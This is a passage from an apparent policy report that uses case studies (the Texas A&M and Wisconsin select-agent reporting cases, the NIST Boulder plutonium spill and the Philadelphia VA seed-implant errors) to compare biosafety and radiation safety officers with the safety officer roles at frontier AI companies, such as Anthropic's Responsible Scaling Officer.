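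The Royal Society of Biology launched another British scheme in 2024 with a group that represents the country's high-hazard biological laboratories. It too has an entry level for new practitioners and a higher one for specialists, according to Labmate Online's *Registration scheme benchmarks biorisk competence* (2024). Bryan Charleston directs the Pirbright Institute, which coordinates the group. He said inconsistent training and a lack of professional status had been among the sector's biggest problems.

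The International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA) requires no experience for certification. IFBA's *Candidate Handbook* (2020) describes a two-hour exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and a fee of $200, or $100 for candidates in eligible countries with fewer resources. By about 2019, IFBA had issued 959 certifications to people in 65 countries.

| Credential | Experience required | Assessment |
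|---|---|---|
| RBP (ABSA) | 3 to 6 years full-time with a relevant degree | Review of application |
| CBSP (ABSA) | 3 to 6 years full-time | Review of application, then examination |
| Biosafety Practitioner (ISTR) | 2 years | Accredited course |
| Biosafety Professional (ISTR) | 5 years | Portfolio |
| Professional Certification in Biorisk Management (IFBA) | None | Examination |

IFBA also has an enforceable code, which ABSA seems to lack. Certificate holders must put the safety of people, property and the environment above their own interests and stay free of influences that impair their judgement. IFBA can suspend or revoke the certificate of anyone who breaks the code.

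But another clause in the code could discourage an officer from taking concerns outside the organisation. Holders may disclose confidential professional information only with proper authorisation or when the law requires it. NIH's rules do not require the officer personally to report violations to NIH. A certified officer at an American university who sent NIH confidential details of a suppressed hazard without permission might therefore break the code while trying to protect people. The duty to put safety first would be a good defence, but IFBA's handbook doesn't explain which duty prevails.

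### The same rules in a younger field

AI safety research is older than the safety programmes at AI companies. In September 2023 Anthropic, a frontier developer, published the first frontier safety framework, a company's policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. A bachelor's graduate who had managed Anthropic's programme full-time since that month would have about 38 month-equivalents by early December 2026. ABSA requires 72, so she would not qualify until September 2029.

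A colleague with a PhD and the same record would have qualified in September 2026. Very few people could have such a record, and nearly all of them would come from the companies that started first. A rule like ABSA's would therefore leave regulators and new companies with hardly anyone to hire except former employees of the leading developers.

It would also exclude most researchers. At ABSA's rate for laboratory work, ten years of studying how AI models fail would count as one year of experience. The lower rate is reasonable, because a researcher may never have had to tell a senior colleague to stop. In biosafety, though, the profession is decades old, so an employer that wants someone with both kinds of experience has many officers to choose from.

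Experience may also lose its value faster in AI than in biosafety. Kruse and Barbeito reviewed the biosafety conferences of 1978 to 1987 and found that many concerns of the first meeting in 1955 were still of interest, including safety cabinets, air sampling and decontamination. An officer who mastered those subjects early could use them for a whole career. Someone who learned to test the AI models of 2023 would still know how to deal with managers, but much of their technical knowledge would already be out of date.

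An examination open to everyone, like IFBA's, would avoid the long wait. But IFBA decided what to ask by surveying biorisk managers around the world about their tasks and the knowledge they need. A similar survey in AI would reach few people, most of them employed by the companies they are supposed to oversee.

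## Late and missing reports at Texas A&amp;M and the University of Wisconsin

A regulator can respond only to accidents it knows about, however well qualified the safety officer is. At Texas A&M University, a laboratory worker caught a dangerous infection in 2006, and the university took about a year to tell the government. In 2019, staff at the University of Wisconsin–Madison immediately told one federal agency about a failed breathing hose but took two months to send a formal report to another. Both universities had a responsible official who answered to the government for select agent work.

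### The select agent rules and the responsible official

The rules implement a 2002 law on bioterrorism. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), a certificate of registration covers specific agents and activities at a single location for up to three years. Everyone with access to the agents needs federal approval. An institution must notify the CDC or the Department of Agriculture immediately after discovering a release that has exposed a worker, and send a form within seven days. Federal inspectors can arrive without notice and copy records. If the government suspends a registration, the institution must stop using the agents at once. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, can also fine institutions and individuals.

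The responsible official must ensure that the institution complies. The official must have authority to act for the institution, be physically present at the site, and ensure that every registered space is inspected each year and that the institution corrects any faults. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsible Official* (2006) shows that the central duties already applied at the time of the Texas A&M case. Under current guidance from the Federal Select Agent Program, the official may delegate tasks but not the responsibility.

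The responsible official has a stronger position than the NIH Guidelines give a biosafety officer. If the official leaves, the institution must tell the government immediately, and it can keep using select agents only if another approved person takes over. But the institution still chooses the official, and the rule does not require it to explain the departure.

### Texas A&M, 2006 to 2007

In February 2006 a Texas A&M worker caught *Brucella* while cleaning an aerosol chamber. The bacterium causes brucellosis, a feverish illness that can last for months, and was then a select agent. In such a chamber, a nebuliser turns a culture of microbes into a mist that the animals inside breathe in, according to a Sunshine Project statement on Scoop, a New Zealand news site. Thomas Ficht, a professor of veterinary pathobiology, was in charge of the experiments, according to *CDC shuts down some research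 at Texas A&M* (2007), a report from the American Veterinary Medical Association.

By about April 2006, the university knew that the worker had brucellosis. That month, three other researchers tested positive for exposure to the select agent that causes Q fever (Dallas Morning News, 2007). The university then had four cases on record, and the CDC had not heard about any of them.

In August 2007 the university said that the infected worker was not authorised to work with *Brucella* and that the laboratory was not cleared for the experiments, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). A prompt report could have revealed both problems, so people at the university had a motive to keep quiet, though this does not prove that anyone acted on it.

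The cases became public because Hammond's Sunshine Project, which was also pressing biosafety committees for their minutes, requested records under Texas's public information law. The requests began in October 2006, according to the group's statement in Fierce Biotech's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*. The university released e-mails about the *Brucella* case late on 10 April 2007 and reported the infection to the CDC that month. In June, Hammond obtained documents about the Q fever exposures.

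University officials said they had thought they needed to report only confirmed illnesses. In Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*, one official said that the university's health policy had not required reports of exposure alone until April 2007. He said the university told the CDC about the Q fever cases when the policy changed, which would still have been a year late. This does not explain the *Brucella* case, because that worker was ill. It is a poor excuse for the other cases too, because a campus policy cannot narrow a federal duty.

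The CDC inspected the laboratory and, on 30 June 2007, ordered it to stop all work with select agents. A CDC spokesman told CIDRAP News, in *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, that the agency had never issued such a broad suspension to a laboratory. In late July it sent 18 investigators, who spent four days on campus. Their 21-page report listed many violations, including these:

- The laboratory had done some work, including experiments with *Brucella*, without the CDC's approval.
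- People without approval had access to select agents in at least seven instances.
- Three vials of a select agent were missing.
- The aerosol chamber opened directly into the laboratory.
- Staff who worked with *Brucella* had not had the appropriate blood tests.

Other infections may have gone unnoticed because of the missing blood tests. The Sun Journal also reported that researchers appeared to have run high-safety experiments in rooms authorised only for storage. Mike McKinney, the university's chancellor, conceded that "we can't always assume we're doing what we're supposed to do".

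Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million. The inspector general's record, HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, dates the settlement 16 August 2008 and refers only to "a Texas University". News of the agreement had come out earlier that year, before a CDC follow-up visit planned for early March. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* reports that an official in the inspector general's office called it the largest fine ever for select agent violations. The rules allowed $500,000 for each violation, and the office had counted more than a dozen, so the total could have exceeded $6 million. The university disputed the count and, like every institution that settled such a case, contested the allegations and denied liability.

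Four of the thirteen allegations in the record refer to the responsible official. The inspector general alleged that the official was unfamiliar with the rules and did not ensure compliance, did not apply to amend the university's registration, did not get approval before researchers sprayed select agents into the air, and did not ensure that the university corrected faults found in annual inspections. Another allegation is that the university failed to investigate whether three workers' raised antibody levels came from exposure at work. If this is true, the university had no basis for saying that those cases fell outside the reporting rule.

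The allegation about unreported exposures does not mention the responsible official, so the settlement does not establish whether the official never heard about the infections, misunderstood the reporting rule, or knowingly kept quiet. Each possibility would require a different remedy. More independence would help an official whose managers had suppressed a report, but not one who did not know that a report was due.

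### The University of Wisconsin, December 2019

Yoshihiro Kawaoka's influenza laboratory at Wisconsin had already had a dispute with NIH about quarantine. In late 2013 it had two accidents a week apart, a spill and a needle prick, both with a low risk of infection. The Intercept (2022) obtained letters in which NIH staff accused the university of neglecting precautions that Kawaoka had promised to adopt. They objected particularly to a plan to use home quarantine for everyone exposed to modified H5N1 bird flu, even people at high risk of infection.

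NIH wanted a place away from the exposed person's permanent home where they could isolate for up to 10 days and that staff could easily decontaminate afterwards. According to the letters in The Intercept's *UW Madison Lab Accident Reports to NIH*, the university responded that it would use its own hospital after any high-risk exposure. Steven Ackerman, the university's vice chancellor for research, gave a milder account in *UW–Madison responds to USA Today opinion piece about lab safety* (2023). He wrote that NIH had noticed a discrepancy in the plans, the university had corrected it, and NIH had approved home quarantine for the researcher with the needle prick.

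The second dispute began on 9 December 2019, during an experiment on how flu spreads between ferrets. Some of the animals had spent about a day with ferrets infected with either an unaltered strain or an H5N1 virus with four mutations in its surface protein. Two experienced researchers were collecting fluid from the animals' noses while a trainee watched. All three wore protective suits and hoods that received filtered air from a blower through a hose.

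Between two rounds of sampling, the trainee noticed that the hose had come off the blower. One of the others had seen it detach, and they reconnected it immediately. According to the incident report that the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2020) later sent to NIH, the cause was uncertain, but someone may not have turned the connection until it locked.

A researcher radioed the laboratory's operations manager, who called the responsible official. The trainee went into quarantine "out of an abundance of caution". The responsible official notified the Federal Select Agent Program and the university's biosafety officer, and consulted the laboratory's medical advisers before releasing the trainee.

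The two officers then decided that there had been no potential exposure and so no need to report the incident to NIH's Office of Science Policy, which handles reports under the NIH Guidelines. They gave six reasons:

- The researchers had handled the animals inside a safety cabinet.
- The cabinet's certification was current, and its gauge showed that it was working.
- The ferrets had been with infected animals for only about 24 hours and were not yet shedding virus.
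- The ferrets were back in containment when the hose came off.
- The researchers had already disinfected the equipment and their protective clothing.
- For those few seconds, the trainee would have breathed filtered air that was still in the hood.

The medical advisers agreed. Most of these reasons are persuasive, especially together. The third is weaker, because the researchers were presumably taking samples to find out whether the ferrets had caught the virus. The risk to the trainee was still probably very small.

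### Who knew, and when

| Date | Who learned of the incident |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2019, or immediately afterwards | Responsible official, CDC, biosafety officer, chair of the biosafety committee |
| Within days | Kawaoka's programme officer at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funded the work |
| 19 December | NIAID, in writing |
| By January 2020 | NIH's Office of Science Policy, in a series of meetings |
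| 5 February | Full biosafety committee |
| 10 February | Office of Science Policy, in a formal report |
| April 2023 | The public |

The public learned about the incident from Alison Young, a former investigative reporter for USA Today. Tufekci, a newspaper columnist, credits Young's "years of dogged reporting" with revealing much of what is known about another laboratory leak. USA Today published an excerpt from Young's book *Pandora's Gamble* on 11 April 2023, and seven Republican members of Congress from Wisconsin wrote to the government two weeks later.

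Young and the university mostly agree about the dates. The legislators' letter, reproduced in WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher and Colleagues* (2023), summarises her account that the laboratory told the CDC immediately, NIAID ten days later and the Office of Science Policy after two months. The university adds that Kawaoka had spoken to NIAID before the written summary, and that its staff were already meeting the Office of Science Policy in January. Ackerman objected to Young portraying those weeks as a delay, and rejected her suggestion that the university had tried to avoid giving regulators timely information.

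They disagree more sharply about the quarantine. Crooked Media's podcast interview *Pandora's Gamble with Alison Young* introduced the case as one in which the university released an exposed trainee too early. The university replied that the trainee had not been exposed. If the trainee could have inhaled the virus, a short quarantine made little sense, since NIH had asked in 2013 for somewhere to isolate people for up to 10 days. If not, there was no reason for quarantine once the officers had established the facts. The quarantine and the decision not to report to NIH therefore both depended on the same judgement about whether the trainee had been exposed.

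### Whether Wisconsin broke the rules

NIH's rules require an immediate report of even a potential exposure at BSL-3. The university argued in Ackerman's *Responding to Congressional inquiry related to oversight of research* (2023) that the incident did not meet this standard. It explained that it had told the CDC at once because the select agent programme has different reporting requirements.

A critic could reply that "potential" is a low bar. When the trainee went into quarantine, the staff evidently could not yet rule out an exposure, and they ruled it out only after their own investigation. The legislators asked HHS whether it had guidance on telling an exposure from a potential exposure or a non-exposure. That was a good question, because without a definition two careful people could classify the same hose incident differently.

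The formal report came after 63 days, so it also missed NIH's 30-day limit if the failed hose counted as a significant problem or accident. The university could argue that the hose failure didn't count as either, or that NIAID, which is part of NIH, had a written summary after ten days.

NIH never publicly settled the matter. In late January 2020 its Office of Science Policy recommended that the university submit a report. On 27 March the office replied that "the actions taken in response to this incident appear appropriate", according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Dec. 9, 2019*, a web page about the incident. The university understandably cites this as support. But in that sentence NIH did not explicitly address whether the report should have come sooner, and it did not tell the university that it considered the incident an exposure. The evidence does not establish a violation,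 but it shows that the university made the first judgement about its own incident.

### Where the reports stalled

Texas A&M was required to send its *Brucella* report to the CDC immediately but did not. University officials gave no reason for the delay, although they acknowledged on the report they eventually filed that they should have submitted it at once. For the Q fever exposures, officials said they had followed the university's health policy instead of the federal rule.

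At Wisconsin, news of the hose went from the laboratory to the responsible official and then to the CDC in a short chain of calls. The report to NIH was delayed because the responsible official and the biosafety officer decided on the university's behalf that NIH's rule did not apply.

If the incident qualified, Kawaoka, as PI, and the biosafety committee each had a duty to report it to NIH. The biosafety officer had no personal duty to do so. Kawaoka told the institute that funded his research but left the university's officers to deal with the Office of Science Policy. The committee's chair heard about the incident immediately but brought it to the full committee 58 days later, after NIH had recommended a report. The other members therefore had no part in deciding whether to report the incident.

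There is an important difference between staying silent about a confirmed infection and judging, with medical advice, that a brief equipment failure was harmless. Wisconsin's officers were open with the CDC and may well have been right about the risk. But their decision meant that the university settled its view of the incident before the Office of Science Policy could form its own. Requiring a report of every equipment failure at BSL-3 would remove the need for that judgement, but it would also produce more reports about harmless events. NIH's 2026 draft policy takes roughly this approach.

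### What public records and penalties achieved

At Texas A&M, the request for records, not the responsible official, brought both sets of cases to light and led to a report to the CDC. That report led to the inspection, the suspension and the settlement. The request also drew the attention of Congress, and at a House hearing on 4 October 2007, Eddie Davis, the university's interim president, was the only witness on his panel, according to Inside Higher Ed.

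The CDC had strong powers once it knew of a violation, but a fine for failing to report deters people only if they expect someone to find out. In this case, a campaigner found out because they happened to ask a public university for the right documents. A private company could probably have refused, since the Texas law covers public bodies. The Sunshine Project has since closed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the case.

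The suspension was probably a heavier penalty than the fine, because it stopped every select agent project in the programme for at least eight months and affected the scientists as well as the university's budget. Other institutions had reason to take the threat seriously. By 2016 the government had suspended or revoked about 10 institutions' permission to use select agents, at a time when about 300 were registered, according to *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023). Three former CDC officials interviewed for the paper considered the registration process very effective. The suspensions and revocations show that the government enforces the rules, but not how many accidents still go unreported.

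The settlement did not bar the responsible official from holding the post again, although the NRC has barred some radiation safety officers in this way. The select agent rules allow fines against individuals, but in this case the university paid.

Outside pressure achieved less at Wisconsin. NIH's 2013 letters led the university to change where it planned to quarantine people after a high-risk exposure. In response to Young's reporting ten years later, the university explained its decision about the hose in detail. It also set up a website that now carries the incident report, which it had marked confidential. None of this settled whether the incident was a potential exposure.

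The CDC heard about the hose immediately, while the Office of Science Policy waited weeks. The same official dealt with both sets of rules on the same day. Only the select agent rules carried fines, but the two programmes also define a reportable incident differently, so the effect of the penalties can't be separated from the effect of the definitions in this case.

The current select agent rules make reporting depend less on one person. Responsible officials must give staff the contact details of two government hotlines that take anonymous reports of safety and security concerns. A Texas A&M worker who knew about a colleague's unreported Q fever exposure could use one today. But in January 2025 the government took three species of *Brucella* off the select agent list, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), and the rules no longer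 require anyone to report an infection with them.

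## Radiation safety failures at NIST Boulder and the Philadelphia veterans' hospital

The officials at Texas A&M and Wisconsin had to decide whether to report accidents that had already happened. A radiation safety officer (RSO) is also supposed to prevent accidents. Two programmes regulated by the NRC show how little the power to stop work can achieve. On 9 June 2008 a researcher at NIST's laboratories in Boulder, Colorado, broke a bottle of plutonium powder. Two days later the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) suspended a prostate cancer programme in Philadelphia, where patients had been receiving the wrong radiation doses for six years. Both programmes had an RSO and a radiation safety committee.

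### Plutonium at NIST Boulder

Most of Boulder's scientists worked on subjects such as time standards, electronics and optics. About 20 people worked on a project to build very sensitive detectors, some of which identify nuclear materials by the gamma rays they emit. They wanted to test these on plutonium, which Boulder's NRC licence did not yet allow.

Auditors sent by NIST's radiation safety committee in April 2005 had already found significant weaknesses in how Boulder carried out the terms of its licence, according to the committee's first report on the spill (NIST, 2008). The committee decided that Boulder needed a full-time health physicist as its RSO. Lawrence Grimm took the job in October 2006, but it included other safety duties.

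In January 2007 the committee discussed Grimm's draft request to add plutonium and other nuclear materials to the licence. Nobody mentioned a particular sample. The committee agreed to the request without setting special controls, assuming that Grimm would tell members if the scientists wanted something very different from their usual sources. The NRC approved the change in April, allowing Boulder to hold up to 15 grams of most kinds of plutonium in "any solid, encapsulated form".

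That August the project's PI asked Grimm to approve the purchase of three samples from a Department of Energy laboratory. Each was about a quarter of a gram of plutonium powder in a screw-top glass bottle. Grimm replied that the samples were within the licence and it was therefore "perfectly okay to purchase them". The supplier was unsure whether a powder in a bottle counted as encapsulated. The NRC answered that it had no definition of "encapsulated" and that the powder was a solid, so the licence allowed it.

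Grimm did tell the PI he was "a little nervous" because the team had no training in handling unsealed material. He suggested putting sealant on the cap, but nobody did. The supplier warned the PI to treat everything inside each bottle's cardboard tube as contaminated and to open the tube only in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. After the samples arrived in October, Grimm apparently unpacked them himself, leaving only the plastic bags around the bottles.

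NIST had a form meant to ensure that a manager reviewed the hazards before anyone ordered a radioactive source. Grimm filled it in on the day of the delivery, and no manager signed it. The day before, he had told the committee that Boulder held no reportable quantities of the newly licensed materials, without mentioning that three samples were on their way.

The guest researcher who later broke the bottle joined NIST in December 2007, after Grimm had held a general training session. He received no radiation training and no badge to measure his exposure. A colleague told him twice to get trained, and the PI told Grimm at least twice that new researchers needed training. Toohey, one of five outside experts NIST asked to investigate, wrote in *Report of Investigation of the Plutonium Spill at NIST-Boulder* that the PI assumed Grimm would take care of the training, while Grimm assumed the PI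 would send him names. The guest researcher told the experts he had thought Grimm was a contractor who looked after the badges.

On 6 June the researcher and a colleague took a bottle out of its bags and tapped it on a marble surface to settle the powder. Three days later the researcher held the bottle in his bare hand in front of the detector while looking at a computer screen. He may have knocked it against a lead brick.

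He noticed what he thought was a crack, put the bottle away, and washed his hands in the laboratory sink, which sent plutonium into the sewer. He then walked down the hall to tell the PI, carrying contamination with him. The PI opened the container, saw brown powder, and ordered everyone out. Grimm, who was off site, arrived at about six o'clock, more than an hour after the PI reached the safety office. Boulder's only detector for alpha particles, the main radiation from plutonium, malfunctioned that evening. Toohey thought Grimm handled the emergency well with what he had.

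### What the reviewers and the NRC found at Boulder

The outside experts described an officer with too little time and equipment. Toohey found that Grimm spent most of his time on laser safety, which kept him from regularly checking on the detector laboratory. He allowed that lasers may have been the right priority. Lasers did pose a danger at NIST. In March 2008, an infrared laser hit a guest researcher in the eye at its headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland, according to Shenkenberg (2008), in *Plutonium scare drives NIST overhaul*. Slaback (2008), a retired NIST health physicist who was also on the panel, called the supervision of work with radioactive sources "spotty at best". He added that the move to plutonium required many more instruments, most of which NIST had not funded.

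Grimm also had low standing. Three managers stood between him and NIST's deputy director, and one of them was the head of human resources. Grimm had no direct reporting line to the more experienced health physicists in Gaithersburg. No one at Boulder had overall responsibility for safety, because each research division answered to its own managers.

NIST's safety staff had stop-work authority, but Toohey reports that they were reluctant to use it. Although most expected managers to support them, they also expected "push-back" from researchers and damage to their working relationships. They preferred to help researchers informally, which in Toohey's view meant that no manager ever had to decide whether a risk was acceptable.

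The health physicists Huising studied also relied on good relationships, but they built them by spending time in the laboratories, whereas Grimm never watched anyone use the plutonium.

NIST's committee blamed a failure of the whole safety management system, made worse by a casual research environment where results seemed to matter more than safety. It found almost no evidence that managers above the project were involved between the purchase and the spill. The committee had agreed to the licence change, so it was partly investigating itself, but it listed its own failure to require controls among the contributing causes.

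Slaback considered the spill "inevitable (or at least highly likely) and foreseeable" rather than an accident, given that the bottle broke after only four or five uses. He also thought that trained people could have used the sample safely and that the experiment didn't need plutonium in that form.

The NRC identified ten apparent violations, including failures to train staff, secure the plutonium, audit the radiation programme, and monitor workers for plutonium they might have taken into their bodies. The two agencies settled through mediation. Under the NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2010), NIST had to pay $10,000, hire an independent consultant to assess its radiation programmes, and make other changes. In return, the NRC agreed not to call the ten findings actual violations.

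The NRC (2010) also banned Grimm from involvement in licensed work for one year, under the rule on deliberate misconduct. The ban concerned his 2007 application to add plutonium to the licence, not the spill. Grimm had written that Boulder had procedures for every relevant part of its radiation programme. In fact, he had cited Gaithersburg's procedures for convenience, and he admitted that he never intended to follow them as written. One of them described how to monitor workers for radioactive material inside their bodies, and Boulder had no procedure in place for this.

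Grimm had also written that entering the laboratories required a coded key card. The laboratory with the plutonium opened with an ordinary key, and most of the people who had one did not work with radioactive material. Grimm replied that he had never relied on the door and considered a lockable cabinet the real protection. The NRC concluded that he had knowingly given it inaccurate information on both points.

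An accurate application might have led the NRC to ask for better monitoring and training before the plutonium arrived. Dual accountability is supposed to give the regulator a well-informed person inside the organisation, but at Boulder that person misled the regulator to get a project approved.

### Misplaced seeds in Philadelphia

In prostate brachytherapy, a doctor implants tiny radioactive seeds to kill the cancer from inside. If seeds miss the prostate, the cancer may receive too little radiation and healthy organs too much. The Philadelphia Veterans Affairs Medical Center began offering the treatment in February 2002, using radioactive iodine seeds. Its doctors and physicists worked under a contract with the University of Pennsylvania. Dr Gary Kao, a radiation oncologist at the university, played a key role in setting up the programme, according to Government Executive's *NRC weighs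 sanctions against VA in prostate cancer treatment errors* (2009).

The NRC calls serious dosing errors "medical events", and a hospital must report one by the day after discovering it. Two kinds were relevant in Philadelphia: the prostate receiving less than 80% of the prescribed dose, and another organ receiving more than 0.5 sieverts and 50% more than expected.

The first clear warning came in February 2003, when 40 of the 74 seeds meant for one patient's prostate went into his bladder. In October 2005, the same thing happened with 45 of another patient's 90 seeds. Each time, staff recovered the seeds, and the doctor revised the written prescription in the operating room to show the number actually implanted, which made the treatment match the prescription on paper. The NRC inspected the hospital after the 2003 case and concluded that it was not a medical event. The VA's own radiation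 inspectors, joined by an NRC inspector, inspected the hospital in 2005, and the VA inspectors reached the same conclusion about the second case. When the hospital later reviewed the doses, both cases turned out to be medical events, according to the NRC's special inspection report (2009).

In late 2006 a computer fault stopped staff from transferring patients' scans to the system that calculated the dose each patient had received. The fault lasted for most of 2007, and doctors continued to implant seeds. At least 16 patients had their dose checks late or not at all. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2010) reports that seven patients never had a check, because the hospital could not recover their scans. A later NRC order describes those seven checks as delayed until December 2007.

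The programme finally came under scrutiny in May 2008, after the hospital discovered that it had ordered and implanted seeds of the wrong strength. VA inspectors asked the hospital to review another 10 to 20 cases. It found more low doses, so it reviewed all 116 implants it had performed. By September it had counted 92 medical events: 57 in which the prostate received too little radiation and 35 in which other tissue received too much. The total later rose to 97, or 84% of the implants.

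How much harm the errors did is less certain. When the NRC announced its penalty, cancer had recurred in 11 of the 114 patients and eight more showed signs of recurrence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NRC levies $227,500 fine against Philly VA Medical Center*. Some cancers return even after good treatment, so it is unclear how many of these recurrences the errors caused. The NRC's medical consultant found the placement of seeds "quite erratic" in the cases he reviewed. He also found that the extra radiation could have contributed to one patient's rectal bleeding.

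The NRC found that the hospital's written procedure did not require anyone to verify the dose after an implant. The hospital had not taught its contract physicists to identify and report medical events, and it had no plan for checking doses when the computer link failed. Employees and contractors each assumed that someone else was responsible for safety. The NRC also judged that the RSO and the radiation safety committee had not overseen the programme adequately.

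The penalty was $227,500, the second largest the NRC had imposed on a medical facility, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NRC fines Phila. VA $227,500 over prostate care* (2010). Most of it came from two violations, the lack of a procedure for verifying doses and the lack of a backup for the computer link. The NRC fined the VA $104,000 for each, the legal maximum and ten times its usual starting amount. The VA paid in April 2010.

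### The defence

Kao was the responsible doctor in 91 of the 97 events. VA investigators concluded that he had known about the low doses and, in some cases, about seeds outside the prostate, but had not told the RSO. A separate hospital inquiry concluded that he chose not to alert senior management or the radiation safety committee. In February 2011 the NRC prohibited him from licensed work until he completed training and proved that he could recognise and report medical events.

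Kao told the NRC that he was no longer using radioactive material and would make sure he knew the current rules before treating anyone with it again. The NRC had mainly asked about his present and future work, so his answers neither defended the earlier treatments nor admitted fault in them. The NRC had accepted a rewritten prescription in 2003, and it found that the hospital had never told one doctor, whom the NRC did not name, to report conditions that might lead to a violation. Both facts help Kao's case, but they don't explain why a doctor who knew that doses were low would continue without raising the problem.

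The VA at first disputed seven of the eight apparent violations, then accepted them all in January 2010. But it continued to contest the number of medical events. It asked to withdraw about three-quarters of its reports based on an outside panel's review, which had used different criteria. This would have reduced the number of affected patients from 98 to 19, according to *VA responds to NRC report on brachytherapy violations*, an article on the medical imaging news site AuntMinnie.

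The NRC refused because the panel's criteria did not match the legal definition. That definition determines how many events the hospital should have reported, but not how many patients received bad treatment. Doctors may reasonably disagree about which doses are harmful, but even the VA's figure would mean a serious error for one patient in six.

The VA had a better argument about how the problem came to light, because the hospital itself found the wrong seeds and the VA's inspectors then widened the search. At Texas A&M, by contrast, an outside campaigner made the infections public. The NRC acknowledged the VA's role but did not reduce the penalty for it, because the NRC had needed to intervene substantially before the VA reviewed all the cases properly.

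### Power, resources or information

The investigators' findings suggest different weaknesses in the two officers' positions:

| | NIST Boulder | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Safety staff could stop work, and scientists needed the RSO's authorisation to acquire radioactive sources | NRC rules required the hospital to let its RSO stop unsafe operations |
| Time and equipment | RSO mostly worked on laser safety and had few instruments | Shortages not among the causes in the NRC's penalty notice |
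| Information | RSO knew that the plutonium was a powder in a glass bottle and that the team lacked training | RSO did not hear about low doses from the doctor, but inspectors had investigated two misplaced implants |
| Use of the position | Approved the purchase and did not watch the work | Did not oversee the programme adequately, according to the NRC |

Grimm had the power and the information to prevent the spill. When the PI asked him to approve the purchase, he could have refused, insisted on a stronger container, or kept the bottles locked up until everyone had been trained. He could have done any of this without halting an experiment in front of angry colleagues.

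If the safety officer had spent more time in the laboratory, he might have noticed the torn bags and the bare hands. His workload is therefore a real excuse for failing to supervise the experiment, but a poor one for approving the purchase. NIST's committee also found that he did not seem to understand his responsibilities and authority, and that the policy manual describing them was out of date. In his e-mails about the purchase, he mostly asked whether the licence allowed the plutonium, rather than whether an inexperienced team could use it safely.

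The Philadelphia RSO is harder to judge. The officer lacked information that the doctor had, and the contractors did not properly understand whom to report problems to. But after two patients had seeds implanted in their bladders, the officer had good reason to ask for later patients' dose results. Asking would have revealed either the low doses or the missing checks. The evidence suggests that the officer had enough power but did not look closely enough, although the NRC's decision that the 2003 case was not a medical event would have made it easier to stop looking.

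The NRC had a chance to intervene at both sites, and each time it settled the matter by applying a definition. At NIST, it decided that a powder in a bottle was a permitted solid. At the Philadelphia hospital, it decided that a misplaced implant was acceptable if the doctor had revised the prescription. A safety officer who wanted to object would then have had to be stricter than the regulator, without the support of its rules.

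Section 35.24, which guarantees a hospital RSO sufficient authority, time and resources, did not apply to NIST Boulder because its licence was for research. But NIST's own policies gave its safety staff similar powers, so the Boulder case casts doubt on whether guaranteeing stop-work authority is effective when officers expect to lose their colleagues' goodwill by using it. NIST's committee had also asked for a full-time health physicist as RSO, but the one NIST hired spent most of his time on lasers, which shows the weakness of requiring "sufficient" time without setting a minimum.

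The guarantee did apply in Philadelphia. It entitles the RSO to the means to identify problems, but it does not require doctors to send the RSO their results. In its penalty notice, the NRC faulted the RSO's oversight but did not cite a violation of section 35.24. Perhaps the hospital had given the RSO enough authority and the RSO did not use it. The NRC fined the hospital for poor procedures, training and reporting, and the notice does not show how weak an RSO's position must be before the NRC treats it as a violation.

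### Changes after 2008

NIST stopped research with radioactive material at Boulder and decontaminated the site. It appointed new radiation safety officers at Boulder and Gaithersburg, created a senior safety executive position to which both sites' safety offices report, and provided more staff and equipment. It also made a research director responsible for safety in all of Boulder's laboratories.

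The NRC's order requires NIST to complete a hazard analysis before radioactive work starts. NIST's radiation safety committee must now check every licence application for accuracy. Such a check would have given someone a chance to question Grimm's claims about procedures and key cards. These changes address most of what the reviewers criticised, but the order does not reserve any of the RSO's time for radiation safety.

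The NRC found no safety-significant violations in its inspections between the spill and the 2010 settlement. In February 2021 a fuel element overheated in NIST's research reactor at Gaithersburg, and the NRC found seven violations. The reactor is a separate operation, so the accident is weak evidence about the reforms at Boulder.

The Philadelphia hospital rewrote its procedure to require a dose check after every implant. Staff could do implants only when the planning computer was working, and they had to stop if they were uncertain about any part of the treatment. This made stopping the responsibility of the people in the operating room, where a radiation safety officer would rarely be present.

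The hospital also revised its contract to place the radiation oncology services under the RSO. Staff had to tell the RSO immediately about any dose that differed from the prescription by more than 10%. The RSO would therefore hear about errors without asking, including some too small to count as medical events.

In August 2010 the NRC fined the VA another $39,000 for violations in prostate cancer programmes at 12 of its hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NRC fines VA $39K over radiation violations in prostate cancer programs* (2010). A notice from the AAPM, an association of medical physicists, attributes the fine to the VA's failure to recognise, even after the Philadelphia findings, that its other hospitals had problems too.

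## Safety roles that AI companies have created for themselves

The NRC licensed both NIST Boulder and the Philadelphia hospital, and it could penalise them when their oversight failed. Frontier AI companies created their own safety roles in the safety frameworks they began publishing in 2023. Those frameworks have since become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. But the companies still largely decide who holds the roles and what the holders can do.

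### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has the closest thing to an individual safety officer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for putting the policy into practice. Anthropic shortens the title to "RSO", the abbreviation hospitals use for a radiation safety officer. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

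The scaling officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's assessment of the risks. The officer also reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, handles reports of breaches, and interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear.

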